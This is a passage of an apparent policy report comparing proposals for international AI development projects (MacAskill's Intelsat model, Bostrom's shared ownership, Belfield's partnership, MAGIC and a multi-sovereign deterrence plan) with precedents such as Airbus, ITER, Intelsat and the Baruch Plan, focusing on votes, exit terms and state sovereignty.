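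Britain rejoined in January 1979 with 20%, little more than half its original share. France and Germany had 37.9% each and Spain 4.2%, according to Key.Aero. The partners agreed on new voting rights for future aircraft, according to Hansard (1978). But for up to three years, the old 75% rule would still apply to decisions on existing models that competed with aircraft that had British engines, where Britain had a conflict of interest. If votes followed shares, France and Germany together had 75.8%, just enough to outvote Britain on those decisions.

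### The United States and ITER

The United States, Europe's Euratom, Japan and Russia worked together on the design of ITER during the 1990s. Congress ended US funding in 1998, and the United States left the next year. The other partners continued with a smaller machine at about half the cost. Construction had not started when the United States returned in 2003, so it had missed little beyond some influence over the design.

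The 2006 ITER agreement is much harder to leave. In the months before it took effect, a temporary arrangement let any party withdraw on 120 days' notice. Under the agreement, a member must wait ten years before withdrawing and still owes its whole share of the construction cost. If it leaves once the machine is running, it must also help pay to dismantle the machine. Europe, as the host, cannot withdraw at all. A departing member keeps its licences to ITER's inventions and must honour those it has granted to others.

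### How far the precedents fit AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. Airbus took almost seven years to get from the 1967 memorandum to its first commercial service. If the largest AI sites kept doubling in size every seven months, they would double about eleven times in that period. ITER is far slower. Its 2024 schedule puts the first research operations in 2034, 28 years after the signing. Fusion is hard however a project is governed, so not all of the delay can be attributed to cooperation. But an AI project could not function under rules that let one member block the transfer of delayed work to another country.

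The Airbus redesign was quick because one company led it without waiting for three cabinets to agree. The blueprint would give its managers roughly this operational autonomy, which also lets managers change what a member gets from a project. The redesign gave Britain its argument for leaving because the new design no longer contained what Britain had joined for.

Secrecy changes what a member loses by leaving. Spain could still read CERN's results after 1968. Each Airbus partner knew its own section well, but no company left with a complete aircraft. An AI project would keep its methods secret, but any member with a copy of the weights would already have the complete product. A government could take the latest model and stop paying for the next one. Its copy would lose value as better models were developed, so access to future versions would give members more reason to stay than anything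 they already had.

CERN may not do military work, and ITER's members may use what the project produces only for peaceful purposes. The blueprint, by contrast, lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits to members. Both older organisations still leave governments some room to protect national security. A CERN member need not share information if it thinks that would harm its security, and the ITER agreement does not require any transfer that would break a member's export control laws. Such exemptions are a sensible precaution for a physics laboratory, but in an AI treaty they would let the country hosting the training run withhold the finished model from partners that had joined to secure access to it.

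Among the earlier projects, only Airbus is a guide to commercial value, and it was slow to make money. In 1989 it was still struggling to show a profit and was about to get its first finance director, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4-Nation Concern Restructures Management*. The Aviation Historian nevertheless credits a single model, the A320, with repaying all the public money that Britain had invested in civil aircraft since 1945. Such a long wait for a return is harder to justify for an AI system that is out of date within a year.

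*Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group* cites the economist François Chesnais's list of conditions that favour such consortia. Frontier AI meets several of them, including very high investment and a supply that a few firms dominate. It fits badly with the condition that partners can divide the product into parts. One country can make an aircraft's wings while another makes the fuselage, but a language model can't be divided into national parts and trained separately. National shares would have to consist of data centres, data, staff and applications, and the country with the main campus would probably gain the most. Spain's failed bid for the accelerator suggests that the countries left out would resent this.

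### A better offer for one member

Leicht expects Washington to try to break up a rival AI project by offering individual members something better, perhaps large American investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely to qualify, because of its close security ties to the United States, and doubts that it would refuse. Even the EU, Canada and Australia, the core of Leicht's coalition, might defect.

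The Airbus record supports this worry. An American contract with a company that the project depends on could be enough, even without winning over a government, as it was with Rolls-Royce. But the same kind of offer that helped to pull Britain away in 1968 failed ten years later, when Airbus had an aircraft that was selling. A joint AI project would therefore be most vulnerable before it produces its first good model, which Leicht expects to take about two years.

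Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, and to forfeit what they put in if they leave. The governments would own the laboratory but could not withdraw their equity early. Countries outside the core could buy guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights, to keep decision-making manageable.

Whether this works depends on how a member's stake compares with what it would gain by leaving. Let *V* be the value of the stake if the member stays, *S* the future payments it would save by leaving, and *B* the value of the outside offer. If leaving means losing the whole stake, the member gains by leaving when *B* + *S* is greater than *V*.

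Suppose, with invented figures, that a member still has $20 billion to pay, its stake is worth $30 billion, and Washington offers it benefits worth $15 billion to leave. The member would leave, because it would gain $35 billion in savings and benefits and lose a $30 billion stake. Under ITER's rule, it would still owe the $20 billion, so leaving would bring only $15 billion and it would stay. Paying everything in advance has the same effect, without the need to collect a debt from a former member. But if the project falters and the stake falls to $10 billion, the member would leave even with these commitments. They can keep a member from accepting an attractive offer, but they do much less when a government has stopped believing in the project, which is closer to what happened in Britain in 1969.

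Some resources are also hard to keep in a joint project. Researchers can resign, and a government could take control of a data centre on its territory. ITER deals with the second risk by forbidding its host to leave, but Leicht's proposal would spread data centres over several countries, each of which would have to accept the same restriction.

### What members give up by committing

The commitment that protects the partners from a defector also deters a member from leaving for good reasons, such as an objection to a military use of the model or a new government's election promise to withdraw. The member would remain sovereign by Malcolm's test, since it could still withdraw from the treaty, but doing so might cost it tens of billions of dollars.

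CERN's members can be outvoted on most things, but they can decline new programmes and leave fairly easily. ITER's members are committed for much longer, but each can veto the total budget and its own share of the cost. Leicht's proposed project would have strict exit terms without that veto. Governments would deal with it through senior officials, whom Leicht calls "czars", and these officials would stay out of technical operations so that the project could move quickly. A member that disliked a decision might have little power to stop it and no practical way to leave.

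A rule in CERN's convention partly solves this problem. Two-thirds of the members can set a minimum period of participation in a programme and a spending limit for that period. Once these are set, any participating state can veto a change to either. An AI project could do the same for the four years of Leicht's plan. Finance ministries would know the most they could lose, and members could reconsider before paying for the next stage. However, Washington would also know when the period ended and could time its offers to match. Since members could not leave during the period, they would also need a veto over irreversible steps such as publishing the weights.

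## A project led by the United States with weighted votes

In Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, the United States held most of the votes, but smaller members had some power to block decisions and could leave on three months' notice. Some people have therefore taken it as a model for an AI project that would include the United States but not belong to it entirely.

### How Intelsat shared control

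The United States had the technology and money to build a worldwide satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why it chose partners. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected the telephone company AT&T to build a system for rich countries if it did nothing, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with a few directors chosen by the President, to create the system with foreign partners.

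To save time, the United States negotiated only with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and settled for interim terms. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. The United States began with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

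The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5 of the 39 points that the other members held. The European members could block these decisions by voting together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them. But on some of the most important matters the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, exactly what those three countries held. The United States had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to Europe. On those matters a united Europe could do little more than delay a decision by two months. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

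Each new member reduced everyone else's share, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973, three years after the target date, and capped any member's votes at 40%. Under the voting rule, reproduced in JAXA's *Article IX*, an important decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their combined share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route alone, but it had lost its veto because it needed three other governors to block the second.

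Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and after the Cold War the United States cared less about winning over developing countries. Intelsat was privatised in 2001. A treaty body, ITSO, still protects the members' shared orbital positions and frequencies, and decides substantive matters by a two-thirds vote (ITSO, *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii*, 2026).

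### MacAskill's plan

MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is important to the industry too, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China might be willing to join later. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy equity.

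The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. Members would stop training comparable models outside the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, which lets the United States run the rest of the project without much delay. These decisions include what values to build into the models, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. A draft treaty attached to the proposal adds several more, such as the choice of contractor and amendments to the treaty.

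Neither list includes the budget or the decision to start a larger training run. Intelsat's partners had a say over budgets and which technology to build, even under the interim terms. If the United States wanted to move faster than the founders in MacAskill's proposal did, they would have to rely on a safety policy to restrain it, and that policy would need two thirds of the votes.

The plan also copies Intelsat's interim stage. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This arrangement is much worse for the partners than it was in 1964. Both sides then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could hope to negotiate from a stronger position later. But the country that controls the first AGI might gain a lead that keeps growing. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up future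 influence if it expects to become more dominant. The partners would therefore be unwise to leave the important terms to the later negotiation.

### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other eight founders would share 15%, just under 2% each on average. Non-member countries that followed the project's rules would receive 10% free, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would get no votes.

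With 52% of the votes, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone, and nobody can pass one without it. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States can block a major decision because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders can also block one, even if they own only 7% or 8% of the equity between them. To pass a major decision, the United States therefore has to persuade at least five of its eight co-founders.

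The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, barely more than the two thirds needed. If one founder of average size dissents, the other eight need votes from countries outside the group.

This second check disappears if too much of the equity carries no vote. If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the American share of the votes cast is 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States then reaches two thirds on its own, and the founder count is the only check left.

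For the United States to have a two-thirds majority once all the equity is sold, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, which seems unlikely. But unsold equity, like equity held by companies, carries no votes. Since the project would sell the 23% in stages, the United States would probably start with 67.5% of the votes and lose its two-thirds majority only when other countries bought in.

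The 10% of equity given away free may also carry no votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and the countries that receive this equity are not members. The table shows the American share in each case.

| Who holds the 23% | If the free 10% votes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

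These figures assume that "two thirds" means two thirds of the votes that can be cast. If it means two thirds of all equity, the United States would always need almost 15 points from other countries. The proposal does not specify which.

The ambiguity matters more because the draft treaty leaves out the founder count and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Under that text, a United States with 67.5% of the vote could release the model weights, choose the contractor and rewrite the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders could correct it by restoring the founder count or by borrowing Intelsat's 1964 formula, which required a fixed number of points on top of the largest member's own votes. Under that formula, the largest member would still need other members' votes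 if its share grew.

### Switches and split weights

The votes matter only if the United States cannot ignore the result. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, and proposes two technical safeguards. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

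If a data centre runs until it receives an order to stop, its host can block the order by cutting the connection. Machines that stop unless they keep receiving permission are safer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which each country regularly sends a message signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centre needs a minimum number of messages to continue. With nine countries and a minimum of four, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines. No single country could stop them, which should make the arrangement easier for the United States to accept.

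The host would still control the building, the electricity and the people who maintain the machines. American companies also design most of the chips, so they would know better than anyone how to get around the switch. Given enough time, the host could probably remove it or install other chips. The switch would therefore delay a takeover and reveal it to the partners, but not prevent it. A delay of a few weeks might be valuable if AI were advancing very quickly, but it would be almost worthless if the partners had no plan for using it.

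Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing to protect the model weights. The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each person knows one other point on the line. Any two people can work out the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it. To require six people, the designer uses a polynomial of degree five, a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. The founders would probably share a short encryption key this way and use it to encrypt the much larger file of weights.

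The mathematics is reliable, but it only protects a stored file. Chips need the weights in a usable form to answer a question, and training changes the weights at every step. While a model is serving the public, its weights are therefore unlocked, in data centres that are half American. Special hardware can hide data even from a machine's operator, but the operator physically holds that hardware and has plenty of time to attack it. The United States could also train a replacement without the file, because it would have the contractor's engineers and code, and half of the project's computing power.

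Splitting the weights also creates a problem for the United States, which could block a vote to release them, but six of the other eight founders could still combine their parts and unlock them. The designers could prevent this by requiring the American part in every combination. That would match the voting rules, but it would also let the United States keep the other founders from using a model they had paid for.

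MacAskill concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the switches. An alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if the others break the agreement. This would be most dependable for chips on the founder's own territory, where the government could cut off the power. Placing half of the data centres outside the United States may therefore be the best safeguard in the plan, and it needs no new technology. But eight countries would share that half, with an average of about 6% of the total each. After a quarrel, they would have to get their sites working together, while the United States would already have 50% under one government.

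### Would the United States join?

MacAskill only tentatively favours such a project over well-regulated private companies, a project run by the US government alone, or one led by the United Nations. The main worries are that it would be an unusual way to govern a technology, that its bureaucracy would make poor decisions, and that it would concentrate power. MacAskill has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems do what people want. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

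Under the proposal, the United States would benefit from joining because its partners would share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee it priority access to chips. Researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project than for the US government alone. If the United States refused to join, other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first.

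The offer to share costs looks weak. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, but 10% of the equity is free, so the United States would provide 58% of the money (52/90) for its 52% share. Its government would be taking on costs that private investors currently pay.

Events since January have made it harder to persuade Washington to accept the plan. In June the US government found that it could withdraw a frontier model worldwide with a single order, without consulting an ally. Under MacAskill's plan, four allies could veto its decisions on deployment. The plan also calls for other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States. The State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica suggests that Washington might try to stop them.

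The allies have more reason to want such a project than they did in January. The June order also showed that the US government is prepared to interfere in what AI companies release, so a government-led project would be a smaller step. MacAskill wants a single project largely because a developer with no close rivals can slow down without losing its lead. If the calls from company heads for a slowdown persuaded the US government, it would need other countries to slow down too, and might offer them votes in return. The US seems more likely to create an Intelsat for AGI for this reason than to save money.

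Membership might not have protected the partners in June. Deploying a model is a major decision, but the proposal does not specify whether withdrawing one is. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone. Even if it is a major one, American export controls could still cut off the partners' access, because the draft treaty does not exempt the project from them and the contractor would probably be an American company that has to obey them. Partners that wanted assured supply would need a clause that stopped members from using their national laws against the project.

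### Shares in an American company

Bostrom proposes Open Global Investment, in which one or more companies, most likely American, would develop AGI without a treaty organisation. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. The host government would regulate them but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom points out that the present system resembles this, because foreigners can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic has since filed to go public.

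This would be much quicker to set up than a new Intelsat, because company law already exists and private investors would provide the money. Rich Americans who owned shares would have their own reasons to oppose a government takeover. Other countries would also receive part of the profits, which could be very large if AI came to do most of the world's work. Bostrom concedes that the United States would collect most of the tax on those profits, whereas members of an intergovernmental project might avoid that tax.

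Owning a large part of the company might not give a country much control over it. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If insiders owned 1% of all the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else owned one-vote shares, the insiders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government with 20% of the shares, the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, would have less than 2%. Bostrom hopes that voting power would be widely spread, but notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta.

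The US government could overrule the owners without holding any shares. Bostrom accepts that it could still block a product, restrict sales abroad or halt development of more advanced models. It can already prevent foreigners from buying large stakes in sensitive companies, or limit their voting rights. Shares can make a country richer when American AI succeeds, but they do not entitle it to use that AI. A foreign shareholder in Anthropic, for example, would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 like everyone else.

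*Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports the objection that even the United States might not be able to credibly promise to respect investors' property. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely governments are to adopt the model, not how desirable it is, and that foreigners' demand for American bonds shows they still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. This reply is reasonable for an investor such as a pension fund, but less reassuring for a user such as a health ministry, because the United States could cut off the service while respecting every shareholder's property.

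### Belfield's partnership without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. Belfield considers giving each country a vote, weighting votes by contributions and requiring consensus, but thinks each option risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would therefore consult its allies but give them no formal say in its decisions. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and US security agencies would protect them.

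Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more received more of the technology and earlier delivery. The programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility.

The allies would have influence because the project would need Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and energy from countries such as Canada and France. They could threaten to withdraw these and build something of their own, although Belfield calls that "very much a second-best alternative", since Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

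Unlike a vote in MacAskill's plan, a threat to leave can influence any decision, including one to start a larger training run. But the threat weakens once the United States has the chips and researchers it wanted. Belfield's timetable helps because the partners would begin with a pilot and decide on each new cluster separately, roughly every one to two years. Each time, the United States would need the allies' contributions again, and they could ask for better terms.

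Belfield also leaves open how the allies would use the finished model. They might have access to it only over the internet, or the project might send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. A licensed copy would protect an ally against another shutdown like June's better than either a vote in MacAskill's plan or a share in Bostrom's company. But Belfield also discusses chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a signed certificate, to discourage smuggling. If the United States issued the certificates for the ally's chips, it could turn off the licensed copy too.

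## A single project with all other advanced development banned

Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding countries would stop training comparable models outside their joint project, but countries that did not join could continue. Members of an exclusive project would ban the most advanced AI work outside the project on their own territory and try to prevent it in countries that had not joined. The middle-power partnership has no such rule, so its model would be one of several competing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban but no joint project to develop advanced AI.

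The case for adding a ban is that a safe joint project does not reduce the risk from other developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies are developing advanced AI and each has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.6%. If governments add a joint project with a 0.5% annual chance, the total rises to about 10.1%. If the joint project replaces the five companies, the total falls to 0.5%. Some critics of a "CERN for AI" therefore say that a joint project reduces risk only if development elsewhere stops.

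"Only" is a little too strong. If the project's safety research cut each company's risk by a tenth, total risk would be 9.1% even with the extra developer. But the project would have to share that research, and some of it could backfire. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models much more powerful.

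### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues would put the project in a single secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its sensitive systems would have no internet connection. Its scientists would undergo background checks, work in separate groups and accept a ban on similar work after they left. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and if they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait.

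Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a suggested cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, puts this at about the size of the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each signatory would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. However, that would not cover developers such as xAI that have their own data centres. In the longer run, members would also keep a directory of AI chips and block exports of chips, designs and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

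The cap is now very low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If chips reach 40% of that in training, 1,000 of them would hit the cap in 29 days, and Colossus 2 would hit it in about half an hour. Renting the 1,000 chips for that long at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost roughly $2 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares MAGIC with two similar plans, one by Tolga Bilge and one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

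| Plan | Only the joint laboratory may build | Nobody may build |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge | Above 10²³ operations | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| MAGIC | Above 10²⁴ | No fixed limit |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Above a "tolerable" level of risk | Above an "unacceptable" level, until adequate safeguards exist |

The last column matters for sovereignty because a ceiling in the treaty would bind the laboratory's managers and a majority of its members, as well as outsiders. MAGIC's members would instead have to trust the project to stop itself. But Bilge's ceiling would be hard to keep because Colossus 2 could reach it in half a day.

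### What a signatory gives up

A government that joined MAGIC would lose the legal authority to permit large training runs on its territory. It would also give up its national capacity to develop frontier AI and some control over its trade in chips. Other members would verify that it was enforcing the ban. It would keep the power to regulate how people use AI at home, and its companies could still build smaller and specialised models, such as those that read medical scans. Its own courts and police would enforce the ban as national law.

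The proposal's weak point is that it does not assure members a supply of AI. Members would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, and later the profits from general-purpose systems. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not promise members the model weights, and they would have the project vet research before sharing it, even with signatories. They also propose no voting rule or terms for leaving. A health ministry in a member state would depend on MAGIC much as it now depends on an American company, but with no second supplier.

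Some countries would sacrifice much more than others. The United States would have to shut down its leading companies' most valuable work. Portugal would give up the right to develop advanced AI, which it is unable to do anyway, and might gain a say in how others develop it. However, a country that preferred to stay out would face export controls on chips, so its joining would be closer to coercion than to a contract, in Krasner's terms.

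### Would a monopoly be safer?

The argument for an exclusive project is that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that a monopoly would end the race, and that an international monopoly is safer than a national one.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developers racing each other face a "safety tax". A developer that connects its model to the internet and gives it more computing power will win customers from one that holds back, so competition favours unsafe systems. The heads of the leading companies seemed to accept something like this in September 2026 when they called for a general slowdown, since a company that could slow down alone without losing out to competitors would have less need to ask the others.

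Replacing several developers with one creates a single point of failure. If MAGIC's researchers adopted a mistaken theory of safety, there would be no rival laboratory to find the flaw, and a thief would need to break into only one building. Supporters can reply that one laboratory cannot undo another's accident, because a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone. This is true of accidents, but a second team could still catch errors of judgement. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would be harder to secure, but it looks like the better version of the plan.

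Whether a monopoly would end the race depends on evasion and on who refuses to join. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble the compute for a leading model. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would fall 27-fold in three years, to the amount of compute that 1,000 H100s could supply in about a day. Governments would then have to monitor much ordinary computing.

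A ban that some developers evade might still be worth having. In the invented example, suppose one developer continues in secret and, because it is hiding, takes more risks than the companies did, with a 5% chance of catastrophe a year. The total annual risk is then 5.5%, well below 9.6%, though nearly all of it comes from the secret developer. Miotti would add a "kill switch", a system, tested in regular drills, that regulators would use to detect a dangerous project, raise the alarm and halt it. They could not use it to halt a project they had failed to detect.

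A large state that refused to join would be a bigger problem than a hidden company. Neither the United States nor China is likely to close its best laboratories while the other's stay open. Export controls would put pressure on countries that import chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans that would later form the basis for a treaty.

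The objection to an international monopoly is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled the world's only advanced AI, whether the project's director, its host country or a majority of its members, would have no rival to restrain them. Miotti replies that a small group of private companies now makes the decisions about advanced AI, and that MAGIC would bring those decisions under democratic oversight. But many governments are undemocratic and would remain so under a treaty.

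*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes two ways humanity could lose the ability to steer its own future: a small group could capture it, or uncontrolled competition could erode it. A monopoly on advanced AI development reduces the danger from competition but increases the danger of capture. An international monopoly should be harder to capture than a national one, because no single government could give it orders. This holds only if the members have rules to stop a majority, a manager or the host country from taking over, and MAGIC's designers have not yet written those rules.

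### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an exclusive international project for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The idea came from a State Department report named after Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who led its expert consultants. They thought that inspection alone could not stop countries from making bombs, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants, while countries kept safer activities such as civilian power stations. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no side would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

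International ownership would also have made cheating easier to recognise. Possessing a national enrichment plant would itself have been a clear violation (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), so inspectors would not have had to work out what the plant was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, reports that mining executives had objected to international ownership of mines, and Baruch's version allowed national ones under the authority's control. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could block with its Security Council veto. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he dismissed "mouthings about narrow sovereignty". Time's *International faces to the sun* reported that some delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

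Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the system of control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each government wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States kept its bombs until the control system worked. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's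 proposal, the United States would instead have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

Gromyko also argued that the proposed inspections were incompatible with state sovereignty. Baruch answered that every treaty reduces sovereignty somewhat and that nations sign treaties freely, for their common advantage. Keohane later made a similar argument. The commission tried to address the Soviet objection by limiting the authority's discretion. Wu describes proposals under which the treaty itself would specify how to distribute the plants among countries, and inspectors would need warrants for some searches.

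In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report that largely followed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

*Cold War to Code War*, published by Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. That matches what Soviet delegates said in public, but it is probably not the main explanation. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed for several reasons,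 any of which might have been enough. Inspections strict enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and many American officials expected their lead to last for years.

The dispute over the veto mattered less than it seemed. Wallace and other critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, without a vote.

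### How far the analogy with AI holds

As in 1946, the leading country would have to give up an advantage, and the dangerous work uses much the same equipment as the useful work. Control would again depend on a scarce physical input, this time chips instead of uranium. American officials believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places. New chip factories are harder to overlook than uranium deposits, but a ban on large training runs could fail in a similar way if developers learned to manage with fewer chips.

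Under MAGIC, the United States and its partners would stop advanced development first and negotiate afterwards, whereas the Baruch Plan let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were in place. This would remove the Soviet objection of 1946, but the United States would have to concede more than Baruch proposed. Stopping first would still be less risky for the United States than giving up its bombs first would have been, because companies that had paused could resume training within weeks if the talks failed.

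The differences between AI today and nuclear technology in the 1940s mostly make international control of AI harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are developing AI and that people already use it throughout the economy, whereas governments ran nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s. Compliance is also harder to verify for AI, and its dangers are harder to picture than those of a bomb that had just destroyed two cities. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, additional weapons add little, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so a government would always have a reason to cheat. But today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and their interests are less directly opposed.

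AI also differs from nuclear technology in how soon a thief could use it. Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need a year to make a bomb, but a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could use the model almost at once. This helps explain why MAGIC would keep everything in one guarded place, while the nuclear planners wanted to spread plants around the world. But the planners' reason for dispersal still applies, because if the arrangement broke down, whoever held the only site would have everything the project had built.

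Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The creation of the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 supports this. However, the failed plan is only one case from the start of the Cold War, and it cannot show that every such monopoly would fail.

### Letting each state stop the project

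The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, aims to create a monopoly that its members could halt. It builds on MAGIC and on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power, for both training and inference, in a few monitored facilities. It would have a strong executive, like the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, so it could act quickly. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Later, countries would regain control of more of the computing power needed to run the finished models, for approved uses.

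A minority of the members, perhaps 30%, could shut down the chips remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a facility with missiles, so the facilities would be far from cities. Members would have something like a national veto, even though the organisation ran the project from day to day.

With ten members, any three could stop a dangerous training run, which protects a small country much better than one vote in ten. But being able to stop the project would not give a country the right to use its models. Because the facilities would also run the models that people rely on every day, three governments could cut off everyone's access to win an unrelated dispute. A higher threshold would make this less likely, but it would also weaken the protection. Only states with suitable missiles could use the last resort, so France, unlike Belgium, would have its own veto.

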